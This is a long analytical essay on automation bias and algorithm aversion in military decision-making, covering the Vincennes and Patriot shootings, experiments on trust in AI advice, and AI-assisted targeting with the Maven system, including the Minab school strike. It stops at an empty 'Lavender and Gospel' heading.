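About half a minute before the captain decided to fire, another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. His own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that someone who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Fogarty also thought that the crew member might have misread his screen, or that others might have mistaken the aircraft's decreasing distance for decreasing altitude. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but that was the height of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missile struck.

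The captain's air-warfare adviser passed these reports on without checking his own display. The captain, Will Rogers, was mostly watching the gunboats, and his large screens could not show an aircraft's height. One gun had jammed, and the ship had turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks.

There was also evidence that the aircraft was an airliner. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members judged from the aircraft's code that it was a civilian flight, but their tactical officer did not recall hearing them say so. The Vincennes had an airline timetable, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

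Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He had told his superiors that he would shoot at 20 nautical miles, but he held off until the aircraft was about ten miles away. At the airliner's speed, waiting gave him roughly another minute and a half. False reports that the plane was descending arrived during that time and left him worse informed about its height than he had been at 20 miles.

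Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the shooting to show that rejecting a machine's advice can be as harmful as trusting it too much. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Fogarty's findings do not support that account. Aegis recorded the plane's code, height and speed correctly but did not identify it as an airliner, so the crew had no such advice to reject. An operator gave the track its first label, "unknown-assumed enemy". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

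The correct data were not enough to identify the plane either. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. An Airbus of that type normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots, while Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400. The steady climb was the best sign that the plane was not attacking, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system.

His superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, reasoning that the crew would still have treated the plane as an assumed enemy without the F-14 label, and that a plane at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. All three officers, who were judging their own forces, cleared Rogers of blame.

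Early press accounts were favourable to the machine, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the sailors who misread the radar data. The case only partly supports other writers' use of it as a warning against trusting computers. The crew did trust an instrument reading, but they had matched it to the wrong aircraft. The case is better evidence that accurate data can fail to reach the person who decides, which also contributed to the trouble aboard the Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, 36 years later.

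### Why it is hard to supervise a machine that usually works

A year after the Patriot shootings, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people cannot watch attentively for hours when nothing happens, and that armed forces should not plan as though they could.

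Operators also learn not to check a system that has long been right. If one in 400 of a system's alarms is false and each operator handles 200 alarms during a posting, about 61% of operators will never see a false one. They could reasonably conclude from experience that the system is always right, which would leave them unprepared for the first error.

Operators who only watch also lose the skills they would need to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave people the rest, which is often the hardest part. Because the machine does the routine work, people get little practice, but they must step in when something goes wrong that the machine cannot handle. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most training, since their operators have the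 fewest chances to learn on the job.

Hawley found that air defence operators who have been watching a system rather than controlling it take longer to notice a problem, and then have to work out what is going on before they can act usefully. He concludes that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The US military has long required "positive human control" over such systems, but in his experience officials treated a "warm body" at the console as enough.

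These mechanisms do not explain every case equally well. The published accounts of the two Patriot shootings do not show that an operator missed an alarm. The crews reacted to false alarms, so a lack of skill and outside information explains the shootings better than a lapse in vigilance does. The Vincennes crew were overloaded rather than bored, and the ship's displays made it easy for senior officers to depend on what others told them.

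### Did the remedies work?

Hawley thinks crews must first accept that the machine can be wrong. They should learn to trust it gradually, through experience, and only in the kinds of situation where it has proved reliable. Training should therefore include difficult cases that force operators to question what they see. Before 2003, training relied on what the Army's own board criticised as "rote drills", which got crews certified quickly but left them unable to cope with situations the drills did not cover.

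He also wants operators to stay in the job long enough to become experts, which is difficult because the Army often moves people between posts. His models are organisations such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, where people stay wary even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. He says engineers should test early versions with skilled operators while there is still time to change the design. The Pentagon usually leaves most testing until a system is nearly finished.

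Simulators can help, but Hawley warns that it is hard to train for extreme situations, when a person most needs to intervene.

The Vincennes investigators recommended changes to the crew and its displays. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him as an adviser, leaving an inexperienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check. The adviser also had to talk to other ships by radio, so he had less time to examine the track. Fogarty recommended strengthening the weaker post and relieving the adviser of the radio. He also asked the Navy to consider showing height on the large screens and to find a way for the friend-or-foe indicator to follow the selected aircraft automatically. An advantage of these changes is that they do not depend on an operator staying calm.

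There is little evidence on whether Hawley's remedies work, partly because the Army adopted only some of them. After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added checks before firing, and taught trainees to question the system's classifications using cases like the two shootings. But it did not lengthen training much, and operators still left before they became proficient. Hawley reports that mistakes of the same kind still occurred in later tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. This suggests the partial reforms were not enough, but doesn't show whether the full programme would be.

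Hawley led the Army's effort to improve vigilance after the shootings, according to CNAS (2017), which published his account. This makes his admission that problems remain more credible. But he had warned the Army about the automatic mode since 1992, so he has a stake in the view that the Army ignored good advice.

Hawley wants to keep the automatic mode because he thinks crews need it when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. During such an attack, an operator who trusts the machine too little could lose the battery or the city it protects.

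### Why accident records can't give an error rate

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's performance in 2003 a "substantial success", and Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that the system appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Adding the two friendly aircraft gives 11 engagements, which matches Hawley's total. He describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, although the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* instead counts attacks on friendly targets in three of 12 uses. The third is probably an incident in which Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the fighter bombed the Patriot's radar.

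The error rate is therefore 18% on one count and 25% on the other. Even if we accept the count of two in 11 and assume each engagement carried the same independent risk, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Eleven engagements in one short war are too few to reliably predict the error rate in the next war.

The rate also depends on what we divide by. If friendly aircraft had passed through Patriot's reach 10,000 times during the war, the two shootings would amount to one in every 5,000 passes. A pilot would care most about that figure, while a commander deciding whether to believe a particular alarm would want to know what share of alarms are false.

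Neither measures how well people supervise the machine, because the operator may have contributed nothing to a successful shot in automatic mode. To judge the operator, we would need to know how often the machine was wrong and how often a person then stopped it. An error that a crew catches causes no accident and may never be reported, so accident records mostly contain the errors that crews didn't catch.

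In the month before the Vincennes shooting, American warships in the Persian Gulf challenged approaching aircraft by radio 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. None led to a shooting, so crews could evidently handle many uncertain contacts. But two airliners are too few to show how often a crew under attack would mistake one for a fighter. Challenges can also be dangerous. On 8 June 1988, a British Airways flight nearly collided with another airliner after obeying an American frigate's instruction to turn.

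A record of wrongful shootings also leaves out failures to shoot. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors, and Fogarty listed that attack among the reasons Rogers fired. A crew that never fired would have a friendly-fire rate of zero, but it would leave the ships it was protecting open to attack.

Armed forces could measure supervision more directly by planting false tracks in exercises and counting how many the crews catch and how many real threats they wrongly dismiss. Hawley's reports of mistakes in Patriot tests come closest to this, but he gives no counts.

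## When do people wrongly trust or wrongly reject a machine's advice?

People seem more willing to take a machine's advice, good or bad, when a task is hard and when they doubt their own ability. Knowing a little about AI may also have this effect, though the evidence is weaker. In one experiment, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed bad advice less than half as often as other young people. Their education may be the reason, but the experiment can't show this.

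### Two errors and how to count them

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice that is right. The aircraft experiments described below measure only errors of commission and aversion. Participants answer a question, receive advice, and then decide whether to change their answer. When the advice differs from their first answer, there are four possible outcomes.

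| | Person switches to the machine's answer | Person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | Good use of advice | Algorithm aversion |
| Machine is wrong | Automation bias | Good rejection of advice |

Someone whose first answer already matches the advice doesn't belong in this table, because they have nothing to accept or reject. So researchers need each person's first and final answers to count the two errors properly.

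Making people more suspicious of machines in general leads them to follow less wrong advice but also to reject more right advice. Suppose software disagrees with an officer's first answer in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. The officer can't tell good advice from bad and accepts 90% of it, so he follows 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations and rejects eight of the 80 right ones, making 26 errors. After a lecture on automation bias, he accepts only 70%. He then follows 14 wrong recommendations and rejects 24 right ones, which raises the total to 38 errors. To reduce both kinds of error, he needs some way to tell which advice is wrong, such as knowing that a sensor has failed.

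### Redirecting a missile

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that commanders could redirect in flight. A strike might involve 128 missiles, and an operator would have to choose which missile to send when a new target appeared. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the computer should recommend one.

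Sixty-four engineering students trained for about an hour and a half, and then each worked on two problems on paper. A table showed which missiles could reach the new target and how much time remained to redirect them. In one of the two problems, shaded circles also showed how well each missile suited the target, according to a formula. For half of the students, the missile the formula rated highest was the wrong choice, because they had intelligence that the formula didn't take into account.

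The students decided faster with recommendations but were not significantly more accurate overall. They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. Cummings and Guerlain took this as a sign of automation bias and decided that their next prototype would find the available missiles automatically but leave the choice to the operator.

This is thin evidence for a design decision about a weapon. Each student made only one decision with recommendations, and the students who got bad ones also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, so their problem may have been harder. But Cummings and Guerlain could also point to Sarter and Schroeder's experiment on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots with none, and pilots with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that, unless advice is perfectly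 reliable, displays should show pilots what is happening rather than tell them what to do.

Hardly any advice could meet that standard. A display without recommendations can't lead anyone to follow a bad one, but it gives up the benefit of good ones. Whether leaving them out is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is right and how much harm bad advice does.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's, judging by features such as the shape of its tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had only seven or ten seconds, and part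 of the aircraft was hidden.

After most answers, a teammate gave advice and participants could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was a human analyst or an AI, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answers.

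Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so more often in the harder rounds, and those who had done badly in practice changed more often than those who had done well. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues similarly expected missile planners who were short of time to rely on automation to cope with the extra work. In the rounds with advice, participants were most willing to follow a teammate described as a fully tested human analyst, but if the teammate was described as still in testing, they were more willing to follow an AI than a human.

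Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on what people already knew about AI. They measured familiarity (for example, reading about AI in the news), experience (using AI applications or writing code) and knowledge (tested with a short quiz). They then estimated how likely people were to change their answer after advice from an AI.

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
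|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. By this explanation, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, beginners trust it too much, and people with more experience know its limits.

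The curve supports only part of this explanation. It counts every change of answer, whether the participant corrected a mistake on good advice or dropped a right answer on bad advice. The peak therefore shows that people with a moderate background relied on the AI more, but not that they relied on it too much.

In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn give more direct evidence from people who had done badly in practice. The share of their changed answers that were improvements rose from about 50% among those with the least background in AI to nearly 70% among those with the most. People with little background gained nothing on balance from changing their answers, while those with more seemed better at choosing which advice to take.

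Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions perfectly, so the estimates for the most knowledgeable people are uncertain. The researchers also didn't teach anyone about AI, and people who already know a lot about it may differ in other ways, such as being more careful with tests.

### The West Point experiment

Horowitz and Kahn repeated the experiment at West Point with Laura Resnick Samotin, who works there. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course to take part, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

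The researchers thought future officers might follow machines too readily because modern war demands fast decisions, or less readily because West Point teaches cadets about AI and its limits. In either case, the researchers expected the cadets to reject good advice less often than the public did.

The results include several measures that are easy to confuse.

| What the figure counts | Public | Cadets |
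|---|---|---|
| Any change of answer after advice from a human or AI, in the summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Any change of answer, in the comparison of advisers | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switches to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switches to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted for age, sex and other differences) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
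| Rejections of right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The top two rows seem to describe the same thing, but one pair of figures is about half the other, and the reason isn't clear. Neither pair measures automation bias, because both include people who changed their answer after getting good advice. The other rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

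The result on automation bias is fairly clear. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its advice 8.3% of the time, less than half the public's rate of 18.2%. The cadets' rate is also less than half the public's across all the easier rounds with AI advice, but that measure is less useful because it includes rounds where the advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow.

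The figures for aversion are much harder to accept. They seem to show that cadets and the public rejected good advice equally often, and far more often than they followed bad advice. The AI was right in about half of the public's 1,592 easier rounds with AI advice, or about 796. Kahn and colleagues count 718 rejections of right advice, which would be 90% of those rounds and is hard to believe. They counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so the 718 probably include everyone who was right at first, saw the AI agree, and sensibly kept their answer.

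As a rough correction, we can subtract the supposed rejections, which leaves about 78 rounds in which the public switched to the right answer on the AI's advice and about 29 in which the cadets did. If their first answers were as accurate as during practice, when the public were right 52% of the time and the cadets 77%, the public would have needed correcting in about 380 of the rounds with right advice and the cadets in about 60. The public would then have accepted about a fifth of the corrections they needed, and the cadets about half.

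So the cadets may have been better at accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad advice, as the researchers had originally predicted. This estimate could be well off because the practice rounds had no time limit, but the published figures don't establish that the two groups were equally averse to the AI.

The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was human. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not. They did so in 6.5% of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1% with a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. The young members of the public changed their answer about as often with tested advisers (11.7%) as with untested ones (11.4%). These percentages count any change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong.

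Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets match their trust to a system's reliability. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) says the cadets looked at the tool's "own confidence indicators", but they saw a sentence about testing, not a confidence level for each answer. The sentence was also uninformative in this experiment, because well-tested advisers were wrong as often as untested ones. Trusting a tested system more is reasonable if the description is honest, but it would make cadets easier to mislead if a contractor exaggerated the testing.

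### Did education make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues say their findings "suggest" that military education can reduce automation bias, but they admit they can't prove it. The headline in Defense One goes further than the evidence supports, because nobody compared cadets before and after training.

The cadets may have shown less automation bias partly because they were better at identifying aircraft or tried harder. There were only two possible answers, so the public's 52% score in practice was barely better than guessing. Someone who has matched the tail to the guide has more reason to keep their answer against contrary advice than someone who is guessing.

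The researchers tried to account for this by including practice scores in their statistical analysis. The cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice, and practice scores did not predict who followed it. This weakens the objection, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The same analysis casts some doubt on the view that knowledge of AI protected the cadets from automation bias, because neither people's background in AI nor their beliefs about AI predicted it. But knowledge could still have helped. If automation bias rises and then falls with knowledge, as Horowitz and Kahn think, a linear analysis could miss the pattern. All cadets also take some of the same courses, and the analysis can't separate the effect of those courses from the effect of anything else that distinguishes West Point.

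The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were 72% male and attended an American military academy, while the public sample was 43% male and came from nine countries. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had come into wide use. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that most people still know little about AI. This is a good answer about the task itself, but people who have caught a chatbot making things up may be more suspicious of any machine's advice.

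It is also unclear how cadets would behave with a real system. No lives were at stake in the experiment, and the advice was right only half the time, which the participants did not know, so ignoring it did fairly little harm. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, a cadet alone is right 77% of the time, and their errors are independent. For every 100 aircraft, the AI would correct about 22 of the cadet's mistakes and wrongly contradict about four right answers. If cadets accept half of good corrections and a tenth of bad ones, as the rough estimates above suggest, they would make 11 errors by rejecting good advice and less than one by accepting bad advice. They might learn to trust such an AI more, but the calculation shows that someone with a low rate of automation bias can still use advice poorly.

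A more convincing test would randomly assign cadets to take an AI course either before or after the experiment. It would also need to include other ranks. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### What senior officers say they trust

Senior officers have more say than cadets over which systems armed forces buy and use. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war against a strong enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and degree of human control, the number of civilian deaths, and who regulated the technology. After each description, the officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, and Lushenko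 converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

The officers' average trust in AI rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. They trusted it more for gathering intelligence or protecting forces than for strikes. They also trusted it more if a human kept some control and if international rules governed it.

Even 0.59 is slightly more trusting than neutral. But Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reported that service members generally questioned the merits of human-machine teaming in such a war. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because people can doubt a general idea and still give moderate ratings to particular systems.

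The survey provides little evidence about automation bias, because the officers never had to decide whether to take a machine's advice. The descriptions they read also included successes and casualties that someone deciding in a crisis would not yet know about. Lushenko was interested in strategic decisions, but the descriptions were mostly of technology used on a battlefield. It is sensible to prefer precision, but someone who does may still follow a precise system when it is wrong.

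People's stated trust in a machine may also be a poor guide to how they act. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve weapons they don't trust. At West Point, too, participants' beliefs about AI did not predict how often they followed its wrong advice.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Armed forces could ask people to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This would be easy to introduce and would show commanders whether a person usually improves on the machine. But everyone in both aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, so the results can't show whether answering first helps. It might even increase algorithm aversion, since people may defend an answer they have already given, and the screen reminded participants of their first answer before they made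 the final choice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Planning staff usually have time to answer first, but a ship's crew under missile attack may not.

The case for showing honest confidence levels is stronger, as the *Beyond Accuracy* experiment suggested. An informative confidence level for each answer can reduce both errors at once, because people can see which advice to doubt. A statement that the system has passed its tests can't do this, since it is the same for every answer. It may also have little effect on the people who most need it, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people with little trust in AI took less notice of how well tested it was.

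Explaining a machine's advice doesn't always help people judge it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question advice and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, software might highlight an aircraft's tail and label it a match for an enemy type. An officer who doesn't know the enemy's aircraft can't check this, and may find it reassuring even if it is wrong. Showing the tail beside pictures of friendly and enemy aircraft would be more useful, because the officer could compare them.

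Officers may not know enough to judge a machine's advice. Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, writes in a commentary for the Modern War Institute that armed forces will rarely pair a system with someone expert enough to audit its output. He also suggests that inexperienced leaders may defer to machines more than experienced ones. This is his opinion, and the West Point experiment could not test it because it included no experienced officers.

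Some evidence supports training people on a machine's failures. In a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This fits Hawley's view that Patriot crews should train on cases that make them question the screen. But Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. Training only on failures could therefore replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

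Trainees would probably gain more from learning when a machine fails, such as in smoke or with a faulty sensor, than from learning only that it can fail. Instructors could mix these cases with others in which the machine is right and most people are wrong, and score trainees on both wrongly trusting and wrongly rejecting its advice. The experiments described here did not test such a course.

Better displays and training will not help much if people have orders to follow the machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The resulting mistakes would be the fault of the commanders who wrote the procedures, even if every operator could see that the advice was wrong.

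## How much human judgement is left in AI-assisted targeting?

Armed forces that use AI to find targets generally say that a person still decides what to strike. How much that person decides depends on choices others made earlier, such as the confidence level at which the software marks a target and how many civilian deaths a commander will accept. An officer can have little chance of finding errors in a recommendation even with several minutes to review it.

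### From a sensor to an order

Suppose a drone photographs a truck at the edge of a town, and software labels the truck a missile launcher. An analyst confirms the label. Other software then ranks the truck among hundreds of possible targets and proposes an aircraft to attack it. A legal adviser checks the plan and a commander approves the strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes American soldiers practising much the same sequence, in which they find, identify and locate possible targets, rule out unlawful ones, prioritise the rest, assign them to units and fire.

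At each step, the reviewer works with something that another person settled beforehand.

| Step | Software | Person at the time | Earlier human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks objects in images | Checks the label | How confident the software must be |
| Identification | Links the object to stored records | Judges whether it is military | Which databases to connect, and how old a record may be |
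| Ranking | Orders the targets | Picks one | What makes a target important |
| Choice of weapon | Proposes ways to strike | Picks one | Which limits and preferences to apply |
| Legal check | Shows nearby civilians, if its data include them | Weighs harm against military advantage | How much civilian harm staff may accept |
| Approval | Passes the request up the chain of command | Orders or refuses | Who may approve, and how many strikes to aim for |

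Whoever sets the software's confidence threshold largely determines which mistakes analysts will face and how rushed they will be. If 200 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, software with a strict threshold might mark 120 launchers and 30 other vehicles. With a loose threshold, it might mark 180 launchers and 720 other vehicles. At two minutes per marked vehicle, analysts would need five hours to check the first set and 30 hours to check the second. The strict threshold would miss 80 launchers, but with the loose one, four in five marked vehicles would not be launchers.

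A limit on civilian harm works similarly. International law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to take precautions, and to call off a strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a commander lets staff approve any strike they expect to kill no more than five civilians. An officer who sees an estimate of four still has to ask whether the target is worth four lives, but the rule makes that question easy to skip.

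### Maven and the 20-person cell

The software company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, the drone-footage programme that the Pentagon began in 2017. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The software puts a yellow box around objects it detects, and people can check the labels. A user can then select a target, compare nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen.

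Maven also includes language models. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that Anthropic's Claude was added to the system in late 2024. Commanders could then ask for a list of sites such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance, and get a new list within minutes of a strike. Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon, partly because it would not drop its restriction on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was about to finish replacing Anthropic in classified work.

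The best-known figure about Maven comes from Probasco's study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that handled urgent targets and had more than 2,000 people. Many soldiers regard that cell as the most efficient in American history.

The comparison measures how many staff each cell needed for what Probasco judged to be similar performance. It includes no count of targets, errors or civilian deaths for either cell. The corps was also only training, though it fired live rounds at practice targets, whereas the Iraq cell was fighting a war. Kahn and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. But the hundredfold difference is in staff, 2,000 versus 20, and doesn't show how long either cell spent on a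 target.

Targeting can get faster without reducing human judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, 100 minutes of work would shrink to three, making it 33 times faster with no less analysis. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and language models another five times. If those gains multiply to 50, the 100 minutes become two, and analysis loses one of its three minutes. These are loose remarks, so the calculation can't show that Maven's users think less. It does show that large time savings can be harmless up to a point, beyond which they reduce the time left for analysis.

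People needed to check Maven's labels, at least in earlier versions. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. At 60%, people would have to catch 400 errors in every 1,000 labels. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then, and a labelling error is still several steps from a wrongful strike. But analysts who only confirm or reject what the software marks will not find what it missed.

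### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used Maven in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Central Command claimed that it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. CSIS gives no earlier figure for comparison, and the total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were within range. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

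American officials have confirmed the general role of AI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven combined intelligence, identified the unit best placed to attack a target and proposed how to do it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI helped staff sift data quickly but that humans made the final decision on what to strike and when (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*). Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed.

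Nobody has published how often people rejected Maven's suggestions. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and American forces struck about that many. These figures don't show that officers approved every suggestion, because some of the targets struck may have come from elsewhere, and reporters may have confused targets suggested with targets struck.

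Even at one target every 86 seconds, 20 reviewers each working 12 hours a day would have a total of 14,400 minutes a day, which is about 14 minutes per target. The table applies the same assumption to the whole 38-day campaign. It also includes a goal that Probasco attributes to Army leaders, which is to make 1,000 decisions in one hour to choose or dismiss a target.

| Pace | Average gap between targets | Time per target with 20 reviewers |
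|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 13,000 in 38 days | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 in one hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

If two people had to check each target separately, the times in the last column would halve. The times would be longer with more reviewers or with targets prepared before the war. The Pentagon does not appear to have published its real staffing. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts wanted the Pentagon's renamed AI office to share more with the public, as it had under its old name.

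An average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. They might spend five minutes on each of 900 targets that look straightforward, which would leave 99 minutes for each of the other 100. That would be sensible if the 900 really are straightforward.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Some earlier counts were higher.

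President Trump first blamed Iran, without giving evidence. ProPublica reported that researchers had authenticated video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and that the United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. An American official told Michigan Public (2026) that the United States opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found it at fault. In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings. By mid-October officials said the inquiry was nearly complete, although the Pentagon still described it as ongoing. Hegseth's advisers had said they would hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest.

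Much of the public information about AI's part therefore comes from leaks. Several newspapers have repeated one Bloomberg investigation, so they don't independently confirm it. But The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* says Bloomberg drew on more than two dozen current and former officials.

| Claim | Basis | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Video, missile fragments, preliminary US assessment | Strong evidence, no formal admission |
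| The main targeting database still listed the site as military | Officials familiar with the inquiry | Credible, but the report is unpublished |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Officials familiar with the inquiry | Reported; Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault |
| AI chose the school by itself | No published evidence | Not established |
| The strike was a war crime | UN-backed fact-finding mission | "Reasonable grounds", in the mission's words; no court has ruled and the White House dismissed the report |

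The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By about 2017, it was walled off from the military area and had separate entrances, and images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Seven years later, that database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

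Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag intelligence that was old or inconsistent. If so, this was automation bias, specifically an error of omission. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the company afterwards added a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and the tool has already found some.

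Earlier accounts had played down AI's role. In March, officials told the New York Times that human error, not new technology, was probably to blame, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the initial speculation about AI wrong. Klare reports that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though he also calls AI's part in the strike unclear. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people failed to update a record and others may then have relied on software to catch the error.

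The pace of the campaign made this more likely. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the work of listing proposed targets, which had once taken hours. The order for an overwhelming first assault also left less time to finalise targets, according to the officials in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon had cut the teams that map civilian life around possible targets, and nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site.

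A reviewer with fourteen minutes could have opened a recent satellite image and seen a playground. But the database had listed the site as military for years, so the case would have seemed straightforward and given the reviewer little reason to look. One reviewer with a current photograph would probably have been more useful than three who all read the same outdated record.

### Lavender and Gospel

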